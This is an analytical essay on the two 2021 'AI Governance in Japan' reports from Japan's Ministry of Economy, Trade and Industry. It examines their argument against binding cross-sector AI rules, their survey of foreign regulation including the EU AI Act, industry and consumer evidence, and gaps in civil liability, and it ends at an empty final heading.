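# METI's "AI Governance in Japan" reports of 2021 and their case against binding AI rules

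## Where the two reports came from and the terms they use

In 2021, expert groups convened by Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published two reports titled "AI Governance in Japan" on how the country should govern artificial intelligence. The interim report, Ver. 1.0, came out on 15 January, and the revised report, Ver. 1.1, on 9 July. Both concluded that legally binding requirements for AI systems across all sectors were unnecessary "at the moment", and that Japan should rely mainly on non-binding guidelines to help companies put broad AI principles into practice.

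### The government's request

According to METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.0* (2021), two government plans, the AI Strategy 2019 (in a later revision) and the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2020, asked the relevant ministries to work out what form AI governance should take in Japan. The plans listed regulation, standardization, guidelines and audits among the instruments to consider. METI's Japanese slides on the interim report, *我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0* (2021), name the responsible bodies as the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, and METI. According to NBR's *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, METI's usual role in this division of labour was to promote industrial innovation and connect policy principles with business practice.

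The ministries had to design governance that served both the competitiveness of Japanese industry and the social acceptance of AI. Their mandate listed binding regulation among the possible instruments, so it left open whether the rules should be binding. It did not name protection from harm as a separate aim, but included it through the AI principles that the ministries' work was meant to put into practice.

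### The basic terms

AI principles are statements of broad aims for building and using AI. Japan's set, the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, dates from March 2019 and has seven headings: human-centricity, education and literacy, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined heading for fairness, accountability and transparency. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published five principles in May 2019, and the G20 leaders adopted a version of them a month later. The Expert Groups thought that governments were close to agreeing on the principles and that the discussion had moved on to how to carry them out. Carrying them out is difficult because a principle such as fairness doesn't specify what an engineer should test when building a model to screen loan applications.

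It is also somewhat unclear whom the Japanese principles apply to. They are addressed to society, "especially state legislative and administrative bodies", while a separate set of principles for research and use covers developers and operators. In METI's *AI Governance in Japan Ver. 1.1* (2021), the Expert Group inferred that companies need not cover all seven headings, and that fair competition and innovation are largely the state's responsibility.

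Soft law means guidelines, standards and codes that guide conduct without legal force. For example, the AI Utilization Guidelines of the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications explain what to watch for under each principle, but a company does not break the law by ignoring them. Ichikawa (2025), in *Norms in New Technological Domains*, still described Japan's AI policy as an agile "soft-law approach".

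Horizontal regulation applies to AI systems across sectors. A law requiring every company to keep records of its AI systems' decisions about people would be horizontal, because it would apply to banks and hospitals alike. A safety approval for self-driving cars would not be horizontal, because it would apply to only one sector. The Expert Groups concluded against only those rules that are both horizontal and binding. They recommended horizontal guidelines and left room for binding rules in particular sectors.

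A risk-based approach makes intervention proportionate to risk. For example, a program that recommends films might face no duties, while one that reads medical scans would face many.

The reports define AI governance as the design and operation of technological, organizational and social systems by stakeholders to manage the risks of AI "at levels acceptable to stakeholders" and maximize its positive impact. This definition is not quite neutral, because it aims for acceptable risk rather than the least possible risk and makes the benefits of AI part of the goal. What counts as acceptable also depends heavily on who counts as a stakeholder.

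In both reports, "AI" means "weak AI", and in particular machine learning, in which a system derives its behaviour from data. Weak AI performs particular tasks, such as recognising images or scoring credit, unlike a hypothetical machine with general, human-like intelligence. The Expert Groups restricted the term to weak AI because that was the kind that had reached practical use. Their conclusion, including the words "at the moment", is therefore about the systems of 2021.

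### The Governance Innovation report

Much of the reasoning about regulation in the two AI reports comes from an earlier METI project. In 2019 the ministry set up a study group on governance in "Society 5.0", the Japanese government's name for a human-centred society that closely integrates cyberspace and physical space. University of Tokyo economist Noriyuki Yanagawa chaired the group. METI (2020) published its findings in July 2020 as *Governance Innovation*, which covers digital technology in general.

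The study group started its argument by describing conventional regulation, in which a legislature writes detailed rules of conduct, an authority checks compliance at intervals, and agencies or courts punish violations. The group thought this had worked well enough when society changed slowly, people collected the data and made the decisions, and business mostly stayed within national borders. It argued that digitalization removes each of these conditions.

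Rule-making works less well because detailed rules usually assume a particular technology. Japanese law requires periodic inspections of certain plants and often assumes that people will do them by eye or by tapping with hammers, although sensors can monitor the same equipment continuously and detect faults too slight for a person to notice. The Installment Sales Act set a uniform ceiling on card lending based on criteria such as income and household size, while newer methods score each borrower from purchase histories. Machine learning also makes software harder to check. Testers used to check whether software followed its designed rules, but a learning system's parameters change with the data it receives, and with deep learning it is hard to establish afterwards why the system produced a given output.

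These examples support the claim that rules fixing a particular method can become outdated, which is narrower than the claim that law cannot keep up. Japan already let operators run high-pressure gas plants for up to eight years without the usual annual shutdown if they met conditions on new technology and risk management. In March 2020 the cabinet adopted a bill to let card companies use data-based credit checks if METI's minister certified the method. In both cases, a legal requirement replaced the rule that had fixed the method.

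The study group argued that monitoring is difficult because outsiders cannot see what software does. It cited Volkswagen, whose cars ran a program that lowered emissions during tests and went undetected for about six years. Enforcement is difficult because civil and criminal liability in Japan rests, in principle, on intent or negligence, and it is hard to call someone negligent for a result that was very difficult to predict. The group feared that developers would not learn from punishment in such cases which precautions to take, and that uncertainty over liability would give companies a reason to hide faults.

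It proposed replacing rule-based regulation with goal-based regulation. The law would name the value it protects, such as safety, privacy or fair competition, and let each company choose how to protect it. This approach assumes that such values change much more slowly than technology. Japan's electrical safety law had already moved in this direction. It replaced specifications of size, shape and materials with statements of the performance a product must achieve, and companies can consult official industrial standards to judge whether their products achieve it.

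The study group acknowledged that a law that states only a goal gives officials wide discretion, so a business may be unable to tell what the law forbids. Firms without expertise will struggle to account for their conduct, and some will do too much while others do too little. To address these problems, the group proposed non-binding guidelines and standards, which companies, users, engineers, academics and auditors would discuss, with the government as facilitator. This is the origin of the "intermediate guideline" in the AI reports. The group warned that officials could still hinder innovation if they applied the guidelines as though they were law.

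The proposal for monitoring was "comply and explain". The phrase adapts "comply or explain", the rule in corporate governance codes that a company must either follow a principle or give its reasons for not following it. Under "comply and explain", the company must meet the goal, explain how its systems meet it and how it controls the risks, and then respond to feedback. Assurance would range from a self-check to an external audit, depending on how much trust the case required. For important matters, a law could require disclosure or an audit, as it already does for the accounts of listed companies. Regulators could also draw real-time data directly from companies' systems instead of waiting for periodic reports. Some such check is clearly necessary, because in the Volkswagen case the regulator knew too little and the company used what it knew to mislead.

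Enforcement would change too. Penalties would depend on the social impact of a violation, whereas conventional law sets uniform penalties for each type of conduct. They could include publicity or exclusion from public tenders. After a serious AI accident, a committee would investigate the cause. Prosecutors could decline to prosecute a company that had taken adequate precautions, reported the accident, cooperated with the investigation and promised improvements. The group acknowledged that Japan would have to reform its criminal law to allow this, and it suggested insurance to compensate victims.

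The scheme still relies on law to set the goals, and companies are to find innovative ways to achieve these "goals provided by laws". The study group's vice chair, the legal scholar George Shishido, wrote in his preface that the group was not aiming merely at "the easing of regulations". Both AI reports repeat the phrase about laws when they summarise the scheme, but their own goals are the Social Principles, a non-statutory text adopted by a government council. METI officials presented the two lines of work side by side at a meeting of the Japan Deep Learning Association (JDLA) in February 2021, and JDLA's *Study Group ‘AI governance and its Evaluation’ Report on the Session #9* (2021) also treats those principles as a goal. The 2020 scheme therefore combines binding goals with non-binding advice on how to meet them, whereas in the AI reports both the goals and the advice are non-binding,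 except where existing statutes, such as those on personal data, already apply.

### The objection that innovation came first

In its second report (METI, 2021), published in July 2021, the study group proposed "agile governance", a repeating cycle in which those responsible analyse risks, set goals, design and run a system, evaluate the results and revise the goals if conditions have changed. METI (2022) presented the third report as a commentary on the first two.

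When METI invited comments on a draft of the third report in spring 2022, one respondent objected that it gave innovation top priority. The respondent argued that innovation is a means, and that a human-centred society and the varied happiness of individuals should come first. METI replied in *GOVERNANCE INNOVATION Ver.3* (2022) that it shared this view. It said the "ultimate goals" were people's happiness and liberty, as the second report had said, and that governance too was only a means to them. This reply makes the official ranking clear but is less helpful when the aims conflict, and the second report itself acknowledged that most systems have several goals that trade off against one another.

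Another respondent found it unacceptable for companies to become "designers of rules". The respondent said this favoured business over individuals and might conflict with Article 41 of the constitution, which makes the Diet, Japan's parliament, the sole law-making organ. METI denied any conflict and replied that companies hold most of the relevant information. The draft had also said that the role of regulation was not to impose specific duties or prohibitions on businesses. After a complaint, METI changed "not" to "not only".

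### The authors and the revision

Different people wrote the AI reports, though Katsuya Uenoyama, head of the AI company PKSHA Technology, sat on the study group and both Expert Groups. The Expert Group on Architecture for AI Principles to be Practiced, which produced Ver. 1.0, had 14 members under Toshiya Watanabe of the University of Tokyo. Seven came from companies, including Panasonic, NTT Data, Microsoft Japan, the insurer Tokio Marine & Nichido and the audit firm PricewaterhouseCoopers Aarata. Five were academics, including law professors and a computer scientist, and two were practising lawyers. No member came from a consumer organisation, although the group's definition of governance depends on what stakeholders will accept.

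METI opened the interim report to public comment from 15 January to 13 February 2021. It received 18 submissions from Japan and abroad, according to its summary of the comments and its replies, *「我が国のAIガバナンスの在り方 ver. 1.0（AI社会実装アーキテクチャー検討会 中間報告書）」の意見募集に寄せられた御意見について* (2021). One submission pointed out that the consumer viewpoint was missing, and METI responded by adding members who could provide it.

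The successor body, the Expert Group on How AI Principles Should be Implemented, had 19 members, again under Watanabe. Thirteen had served on the first group, and Panasonic replaced its representative. The newcomers included Yukiko Furuya of the Consumer Conference for Sustainability, Etsuko Masuda of the Japan Association of Consumer Affairs Specialists, and two specialists from the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology, a public research body. Ver. 1.1 appeared with a first set of guidelines and took account of the European Commission's April 2021 proposal for an AI law. It repeated word for word the January report's statement that binding horizontal requirements were unnecessary.

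## What the reports found in existing AI rules in Japan and abroad

Both reports base their conclusion partly on a survey of the AI rules that governments and other bodies had adopted or proposed. The Expert Groups thought each country had discussed AI governance mainly within its own legal framework, and few people had asked what a complete system should contain. They therefore sorted the rules into four layers, following a framework from the Governance Innovation study group.

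### The four layers

The first layer contains the goals, which for AI are the AI principles. The second contains horizontal intermediate rules, which fall between the goals and a company's daily work. These can be non-binding guidelines, binding regulation or international standards. The third layer contains rules for a specific use of AI, a specific sector or the government itself. The fourth is monitoring and enforcement. The table groups some of the examples in METI's revised report by layer.

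| Layer | Abroad | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | OECD AI Principles | Social Principles of Human-Centric AI |
| Horizontal guidelines | EU assessment list; Singapore's Model Framework | AI Utilization Guidelines |
| Binding horizontal regulation | None in force; the European Commission was considering it | None |
| Standards | Work at the international bodies ISO/IEC and IEEE | Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline, the basis for a Japanese proposal to ISO/IEC |
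| Rules for a specific use | Illinois law on video interviews | No example |
| Rules for a sector | Singapore's principles for AI in finance | Road Traffic Act; Medical Practitioners' Act |
| Rules for government | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | A discussion paper by government advisers |
| Monitoring and enforcement | The European Commission's plans for document checks and assessment before sale | "Comply and explain" |

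Countries agreed most on the goals of AI governance. The Expert Groups cited a study by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues, who sorted AI principles from around the world into eight themes, including privacy, accountability and human control of technology.

Guidelines varied more, and the Expert Groups distinguished two ways of writing them. The EU's assessment list, which an expert group advising the European Commission completed in July 2020, is organized by principle, with questions under seven headings such as transparency and human oversight. The news agency Agence Europe described it as an ethics checklist that companies use to assess themselves. Singapore's Model Framework is organized around a company's work. According to Brookings' *Soft law as a complement to AI regulation*, it covers internal governance, human involvement in AI-assisted decisions, operations management, and communication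 with stakeholders. A bank building a loan-screening model would find fairness under its own heading in the EU list, while under Singapore's framework it might consider fairness when choosing data and again when deciding what to tell rejected applicants. The intermediate guideline that the Expert Groups later proposed is closer to Singapore's approach.

Rules for a specific use can be very narrow. In Illinois, an employer that wants AI to analyse a recorded job interview must first tell the applicant and get their consent. As METI describes the law, it covers only video interviews, so it would not apply to a program that ranks written applications.

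Japan was already using binding law to govern AI in driving and medicine when the Expert Groups concluded against binding rules covering all sectors. It amended its Road Traffic Act and Road Transport Vehicle Act, and set safety standards, for "level 3" vehicles, which drive themselves under certain conditions but need a driver ready to take over. In medicine it applied an existing rule, Article 17 of the Medical Practitioners' Act, which allows only doctors to practise medicine. In December 2018 the health ministry announced that doctors remain responsible for the final judgment when an AI program supports a diagnosis.

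Canada's directive, in effect since April 2020, applies to automated decisions by the federal government. It requires an assessment of the algorithm's impact, transparency, quality assurance, a way for people to object, and reports on how well the system works. Japan had only a discussion paper on these matters, and the Expert Groups acknowledged that the country had made little progress on rules for the government's own use of AI.

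For the fourth layer, the Expert Groups contrasted the study group's "comply and explain" approach with the European Commission's plan for authorities to check high-risk systems and punish violations.

### Ways of classifying risk

The Expert Groups found wide support for a risk-based approach, though governments meant somewhat different things by it. The European Commission wanted rules that would be effective without being "excessively prescriptive". The US government told its agencies to weigh benefits as well, and said that "it is not necessary to mitigate every foreseeable risk". There was less agreement on how to classify risks.

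The European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) proposed the simplest scheme. In METI's summary, it divided AI into high-risk and other AI, and only high-risk AI would face binding rules. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected that this would leave too much AI outside the rules and make them ineffective.

Germany's Data Ethics Commission, a temporary body set up by the federal government, proposed five risk levels in 2019. According to METI's outline, AI with negligible potential for harm would need no regulation, and AI with some potential for harm would face regulation as needed. AI at the third level would need a licence, and AI at the fourth would face oversight and transparency duties. The government would ban AI with an "untenable" potential for harm. The number of levels matters most for medium-risk systems, because one just below the European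 Commission's high-risk line would escape the new duties altogether but could still face some under the German scheme.

The University of Vienna, the University of Freiburg and the European Law Institute divided the risks of AI into physical risks, such as death, injury and damage to property, and social risks, such as discrimination, manipulation and a general loss of control when AI makes decisions about people. They thought existing product safety and liability law could handle the physical risks, with some extension if necessary, but that the social risks needed new AI regulation.

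This is an argument for at least some binding AI rules, and neither report answers it directly. The Expert Groups described these schemes but didn't adopt one for Japan or apply any to Japanese law. The survey therefore doesn't show which AI risks Japanese law already covered.

### Binding horizontal regulation and the 14-state paper

The Expert Groups found that no government had yet adopted binding horizontal regulation of AI. They were probably right, since the European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the EU's 2024 law as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI in the world.

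The survey described the European Commission as the exception to a general caution about such regulation, but it also reported two other signs of interest. A committee of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, was considering a legal framework for AI. In the US Congress, the proposed Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 would have let a federal agency require companies to assess their AI for bias. METI listed this bill among rules on hiring, although METI's own description doesn't limit the bill to hiring.

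The Commission had set out its options in July 2020 and, according to Agence Europe's *Commission publishes initial impact assessment on artificial intelligence* (2020), invited comments until 10 September. Option 1 was soft law to "facilitate and spur industry-led intervention", as the Commission put it in a passage quoted by the Japanese business federation Keidanren. Option 2 was voluntary labelling. Option 3 was binding requirements for remote biometric identification alone (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces), for high-risk AI, or for all AI. Option 4 was a combination of these. The binding requirements would have covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight.

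To show that EU members had not agreed on binding rules, METI cited a position paper of 8 October 2020 by ministers from 14 of them, including France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands. According to METI, these countries "have stated that we should turn to soft law solutions".

In *Innovative and Trustworthy AI*, a paper by Denmark and 13 other EU member states, the ministers wrote that they should turn to soft law, which they described as "a supplement to existing legislation". METI's summary leaves out that description. For risks from AI that existing legislation fails to deal with, the ministers wrote that "we need to address these by a risk-based legislative framework". They welcomed the European Commission's plan to propose a European framework, wanted a single set of rules in place of differing national ones, and expected the framework to include a certification procedure.

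The paper therefore accepted binding rules for high-risk AI, with conditions. The ministers wanted high-risk AI to be "the exception rather than the rule". They thought classifying systems by sector and application alone would put too many in that category. They proposed considering both the severity and the likelihood of harm. They also wanted new requirements not to duplicate existing ones, such as those in data protection law.

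Contemporaries disagreed about the paper's main message. *Politico* presented it as a warning against over-regulation, which is close to METI's reading. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a European technology industry association with no obvious reason to overstate support for regulation, cited it in support of new rules for high-risk uses. The text supports both readings, because the ministers wanted some binding rules, but only a few. In *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), France, one of the 14, joined Italy and Germany in claiming to have welcomed the Commission's proposal "from the beginning". This is weaker evidence, because governments may describe their past positions generously.

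The paper is good evidence that EU members were worried about how far the rules would reach, but it does little to show that 14 of them preferred soft law to binding rules for high-risk AI. METI still repeated its summary of the paper unchanged in Ver. 1.1.

### The EU's AI Act, from proposal to law

The European Commission proposed an AI Act on 21 April 2021, between the two reports. Ver. 1.1 explains the proposal's four categories. The Act would ban AI with unacceptable risk, set detailed requirements for high-risk AI, such as AI for recruitment, border control and remote biometric identification, and impose transparency duties on some systems. It would impose no new duties on AI with minimal or no risk, although the Commission encouraged voluntary measures. METI noted that the categories can overlap, so a high-risk system might also have transparency duties.

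METI also matched three of the proposed requirements for high-risk AI with existing work on standards and quality:

- **Article 9** required a risk management system. METI pointed to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI that was still in preparation.
- **Article 10** required relevant and representative data for training, validation and testing. METI related this to the Machine Learning Quality Management Guideline of Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. The guideline covers whether developers have analysed the problem sufficiently and whether their data cover the different cases. For a system that detects pedestrians, these might include night and rain.
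- **Article 15** required an appropriate level of robustness. METI thought a company could achieve this with back-up measures such as a fail-safe plan, and judged the article "mostly compatible" with a criterion for avoiding quality incidents in another set of Japanese guidelines.

The matching suggests that Japanese companies following these guidelines would have had a head start on the EU's requirements. But guidelines and requirements on the same subject can still differ, and METI did not compare them in enough detail to establish that a company following the guidelines would meet the EU's requirements. METI acknowledged that the existing practices, unlike the EU's requirements, were voluntary.

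The EU's later experience raises some doubt that the fit was close. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 for standards on high-risk AI. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest. Standards bodies can be slow for many reasons, but it seems they could not simply adopt what already existed.

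The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. During the negotiations, the Council and the European Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The first bans on particular practices have applied since February 2025, the rules on general-purpose models since August 2025, and most of the remaining provisions since 2 August 2026.

The main requirements for high-risk AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), citing late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed fields such as employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The law also added a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images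 or child sexual abuse material, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

The postponement leaves the law's basic design in place. The European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act* (2026), describes the changes as helping companies while preserving the main provisions and the risk-based approach. Raposo (2026), however, argued in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act regulates too much and that the EU had "only bought (itself) more time".

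### What the survey leaves out

The survey is broad for its length. It covers the EU, the United States, Britain, Singapore and Canada in some detail, and includes bills and draft standards as well as rules in force. Its largest gap is the lack of evidence about results. The Expert Groups did not report how many companies used Singapore's framework, whether Illinois employers obeyed the interview law, or what any of the rules cost. Readers therefore can't judge from the survey whether guidelines protected people as well as laws did.

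The survey also barely covers general laws that apply to AI without naming it. In a footnote to Ver. 1.0, METI pointed out that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations collecting personal data to tell people about automated decision-making. This duty is binding and applies across sectors. It is consistent with the finding that no binding horizontal regulation of AI existed, because its subject is personal data, but it makes the gap in the law look smaller. METI left the footnote out of Ver. 1.1.

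METI's summary of the replies to the Commission's 2020 options covers only companies and industry groups, although METI reports BEUC's criticisms elsewhere. Other respondents wanted more regulation. SHERPA (2020), a research project on AI and human rights, called for a mandatory EU framework. In *Next phase of the European AI regulation process*, ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, favoured soft law for low-impact AI but binding requirements for medium- and high-impact uses. Leaving out such replies makes support for a light approach look broader than it was.

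The reports omit China, though it was already a major developer of AI. They also omit general-purpose models, but this is easier to excuse because the European Commission's April 2021 proposal had no chapter on them either.

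## The argument that binding rules across sectors were unnecessary

The Expert Groups surveyed other countries' rules at length but argued only briefly for what Japan should do. In both reports they wrote that legally binding requirements for AI systems across sectors are "deemed unnecessary at the moment". Their grounds were the opinions of industry and a government handbook meant to improve consumers' knowledge of AI. In their closing remarks they recommended relying mainly on soft law, "except for some specific areas".

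The Expert Groups discussed two kinds of rules as "horizontal": a law covering all AI, and the European Commission's option of binding requirements for high-risk AI in every sector. They concluded against both, but much of their evidence counts only against the first.

### Supporting premises and conditions for future rules

Four further premises appear elsewhere in the reports:

- Law struggles to keep up with the speed and complexity of AI.
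- Prescriptive rules can hinder innovation.
- The benefits and harms of AI depend on how people use it.
- Regulators in fields such as cars and health care have safety concepts, built up over many years, that still apply when a product contains AI.

The Expert Groups also set conditions for any future discussion of binding horizontal rules. They said regulators should weigh AI's potential benefits as well as its risks, consider that technical progress may eliminate some risks, and never regulate a specific AI technology itself. If mandatory rules became necessary, the groups said, regulators should carefully define which uses of AI the rules cover, to avoid accidentally affecting other areas.

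The conclusion therefore does not reject binding rules in principle. But the Expert Groups set conditions only for binding rules, and did not ask supporters of guidelines to show that guidelines work. The condition about technical progress could also justify waiting indefinitely, unless someone sets a date for checking whether the expected technical fix has arrived.

### What companies told the European Commission

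Most of the industry evidence comes from comments on the options that the European Commission published in July 2020. The Commission received more than 130 comments from all types of respondent, according to its *Impact Assessment* (2021). METI reported that many companies and industry groups supported soft law, few liked voluntary labelling, and none favoured binding rules for all AI.

However, many accepted binding rules for high-risk AI in theory, provided that the Commission defined their scope carefully. Comments on rules for remote biometric identification were generally favourable. The clearest opposition came from industries that already faced strict rules. European carmakers wanted to leave the matter to existing discussions in their sector, and MedTech Europe, which represents medical technology companies, thought the existing law on medical devices was enough.

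METI gave no numbers for any of these views. The European Commission's earlier consultation on its White Paper, which ran from February to June 2020, provides some. The Commission published the results on 17 July 2020, six months before Ver. 1.0, but METI preferred the later comments because it thought they reflected the progress of the discussion.

Science|Business (2020) reported that 42% of the 1,215 respondents wanted a new regulatory framework for AI. Another 33% thought changes to existing legislation could deal with the problem, and only 3% considered current legislation sufficient. Among business respondents, 54.6% agreed with limiting new compulsory requirements to high-risk applications. A company may want any new rules to be narrow without wanting new rules at all, so this result does not show, as Science|Business concluded, that a slim majority of companies wanted new legislation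 for such applications.

The respondents' position papers are more informative. The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), prepared for the Commission, analysed 408 of them. At least 31% of business respondents broadly agreed with the proposed requirements for high-risk AI, while 3.7% said that new rules were unnecessary. Among all respondents, at least 23% agreed and at least 12% disagreed, but more than half of the papers did not discuss the requirements.

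These results are consistent with METI's summary of industry opinion but harder to reconcile with its conclusion, because many of the companies that took a position accepted the kind of rule that the Expert Groups called unnecessary. The Expert Groups could fairly reply that these companies were addressing a regulator that already planned to legislate. The companies may have accepted narrow rules to avoid broad ones, and they weren't asking Japan to do the same. But this also makes their comments weak evidence about what Japan needed.

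Companies pay for compliance, while other people suffer much of the harm when AI goes wrong. Companies' opinions are therefore more useful for judging the cost of rules than whether people need protection.

In Ver. 1.1, METI reported no significant change in industry opinion after the Commission proposed the AI Act. Two European industry groups, Orgalim and DIGITALEUROPE, had welcomed the risk-based approach but seemed to disagree with the choice of high-risk fields. A month after Ver. 1.1 appeared, DIGITALEUROPE (2021) supported a clearly defined ban on AI practices "proven to be particularly harmful".

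The Expert Groups also heard concerns about trade secrets. Keidanren and JEITA, a Japanese electronics industry association, had told the Commission that authorities should not demand algorithms without good reason. This objection applies to one possible requirement, which a law could leave out.

### What consumers knew about AI

Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency published the handbook in July 2020. The agency expected businesses to respond appropriately to consumers' concerns, and thought better-informed consumers would use AI more wisely.

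Surveys suggested that many consumers knew little about AI. In a 2017 Fujitsu Research Institute survey on robots and AI, the most common answer was "I still don't have any specific image". In Europe, BEUC found that 21% of consumers had not heard of AI or did not understand its uses, and that 43% felt consumers did not get enough information. People worried about system errors, manipulation and misuse of personal data, but also hoped for benefits in areas such as health care and translation.

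METI acknowledged that better literacy could not solve these problems on its own, because consumers depend on companies for information about how they use AI. The Expert Groups concluded that Japan needed a guideline to encourage companies to provide it. They did not explain why a guideline would be enough, although the Governance Innovation report had allowed for a legal duty to disclose. BEUC, whose figures they used, wanted broader regulation than the Commission had proposed.

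Literacy also does little to prevent some kinds of harm. A rejected loan applicant who understands AI well may still be unable to tell whether the lender's model treats women worse than men, because that requires data about other applicants.

The best reply is that Japan already had some relevant law. In a footnote, METI listed recent amendments to the Act on the Protection of Personal Information that addressed concerns about profiling, the use of data to infer things about a person. The amendments prohibited improper use of personal data and made it easier for people to have a company delete their data or stop using it. However, the amendments as METI outlined them would not require a lender to test its model for bias. The reply also relies on a binding law that applies across sectors, which makes it an awkward defence of a mainly voluntary approach.

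### Whether law is too slow or too costly

The Governance Innovation study group's examples count against rules that require a particular method, and a goal-based law does not require one. A law that forbade discrimination in automated lending, for example, would not become outdated when a bank replaced its model.

Such a law still needs more detailed guidance, and officials can usually revise a guideline faster than a parliament can amend a statute. This is a good argument for adding guidelines to a law, as the study group had proposed, but a weaker one for relying on guidelines alone.

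The Expert Groups did not estimate how much innovation binding rules would prevent. The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* put the annual labour cost of meeting five requirements at €10,977 per AI product. That figure includes work that some companies already do, but excludes external data and services. A start-up with several products might struggle to afford what a large company could easily pay. The US Chamber of Commerce warned the Commission that many small companies would avoid areas classed as high-risk or launch their products abroad. This prediction is plausible, but it comes from a business lobby.

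The Japanese lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe argued in a talk to a Japanese business federation that unclear law can hinder innovation too (*EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応*, 2023). He described a Japanese company that supplied British police with a system for recognising suspects' faces. A court later found the police's use of it unlawful under the European Convention on Human Rights and British law. Sanbe thought that if the EU's AI Act had existed when the company developed the system, it would have known to sell to other customers instead.

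The case partly supports both sides. Existing law stopped the unlawful use without any AI law, as the Expert Groups might have expected, but only after the company had made the sale. Sanbe himself thought that some rules are necessary and others only get in the way.

### Uses, sectors and general-purpose models

The premise that risk depends on use is a strong argument against identical duties for all AI. A program that sorts holiday photographs doesn't need the same checks as one that sorts job applications. But the premise is not an argument against a law that applies only to listed uses or above a certain level of risk, since such a law already accounts for the difference.

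The Expert Groups' best reply is that such a law is hard to write. At least 74 of the 408 position papers in the Commission's consultation called the definition of "high-risk" unclear or in need of improvement. Some respondents thought it was too broad and others too narrow. One commenter on Ver. 1.0 pointed out that an application's risk depends partly on how closely people supervise it, and that a small start-up with very sensitive data may pose more risk than a large company. These are real difficulties for legislators, but companies also face them when they judge their own risks under a guideline.

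Leaving rules to sector regulators works best where a capable regulator exists. In medicine and driving, Japan had regulators with long experience of safety. Recruitment is harder to regulate this way because employers in every sector hire people. A sector-based system can therefore leave gaps unless an agency is responsible for uses that cross sectors.

Britain later tried a similar approach, relying mainly on existing regulators without a new AI statute. Connected by Data, a British campaign group, objected that the government had not given these regulators enough legal power or money. According to Travers Smith's *The UK's approach to AI regulation*, the government kept the approach because it was adaptable, but acknowledged that it could still leave the risks of general-purpose AI unaddressed.

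General-purpose models also pose a problem for the Japanese argument. Large language models are products of machine learning, so the reports' "weak AI" definition arguably covers them. But the reasoning fits them less well, because it assumes that a regulator can identify a use and then assess its risks. The developer of a general-purpose model can't foresee every use. If the model tends to reveal personal information from its training data, a hospital and a bank that build on it may both inherit the fault and be unable to correct it.

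A rule for such models would regulate a type of technology. The Expert Groups opposed rules of this kind because the same technology can be harmless in one use and harmful in another. That argument is weaker when a fault affects many uses at once. But the premise that law lags behind technology applies at least as strongly to these models, because they change quickly.

In the Expert Groups' defence, rules written in early 2021 for the general-purpose models of later years would have involved a lot of guesswork. Sector regulators can still control how hospitals and banks use a model. The conclusion also applied only "at the moment", so a change in the technology is a reason to reconsider it but does not show that it was wrong in 2021.

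### Facial recognition on phones and in cities

The Expert Groups used the example of facial recognition to show why rules should depend on how AI is used. On a phone, it stops other people from logging in. Many users know that it relies on AI, and they can turn it off if it works badly. Cameras across a city can use the same technology to monitor people who have not agreed to this and cannot practically avoid it. The Expert Groups thought regulators should consider such differences, including whether a system affects specified people, whether prior notice is feasible and whether people can opt out.

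The comparison is a good argument against banning facial recognition altogether. It also makes a binding rule for city cameras look reasonable, because the people they film mostly lack the knowledge and choice that protect phone users. The survey had already described one such rule, a San Francisco ordinance that banned police from using facial recognition.

In Ver. 1.0, METI wrote that it may be necessary "to impose restrictions" on city cameras to protect privacy, even when they are used for legitimate crime prevention. In Ver. 1.1, METI wrote that it may be necessary "to consider operational guidelines, etc." to protect privacy without hindering the social benefits of innovative technology.

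The new wording closely follows a public comment on Ver. 1.0, which is very probably its source, though METI never confirmed this. The unnamed commenter suggested considering operational guidelines for cases such as monitoring large numbers of unspecified people, to respect privacy without obstructing the social benefits of innovative technology. METI replied that it understood this as a proposal for guidelines in particular fields, alongside the horizontal guideline, and would consider it in future. It did not mention that it had changed the passage or explain why it had removed the word "restrictions".

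This small change matters because it affects the reports' clearest example of a use that might need limits. Guidelines can set limits, such as on how long an operator keeps images, and the word "etc." allows for other measures. But a city or company could ignore a guideline without breaking the law, unless its conduct also violated an existing statute.

### The gap in civil liability

The Expert Groups acknowledged that victims of AI accidents might not receive compensation. Citing the study group, they noted that a tort claim can fail when nobody can establish who was at fault, because tort law requires negligence. The Product Liability Act makes it easier for victims to prove their case, but its scope is limited. Neither law helps if the company responsible cannot afford to pay.

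Sanbe gave the example of a commercially sold self-driving car hitting a pedestrian. He argued that without new rules the victim might have to sue the developer, the seller and the operator in turn. He predicted that society would not accept such cars and that the industry would soon disappear. The prediction is rather bold, but the study group had also identified the uncertainty he described.

In the European consultation, at least seven business associations and large companies considered existing liability rules sufficient, a view that almost no other type of respondent shared. Consumer representatives wanted to reverse the burden of proof, so that a company would have to prove it was not at fault.

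Legislators could close the gap in liability law without imposing requirements on how companies build AI, and the European Commission planned separate initiatives for the two. The gap therefore doesn't refute the conclusion about horizontal requirements, but it weakens the broader recommendation to rely mainly on soft law, because a guideline cannot give an injured person a right to compensation. The Expert Groups left open whether the solution should be horizontal or specific to a sector or use.

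### The public comments on Ver. 1.0 and later critics

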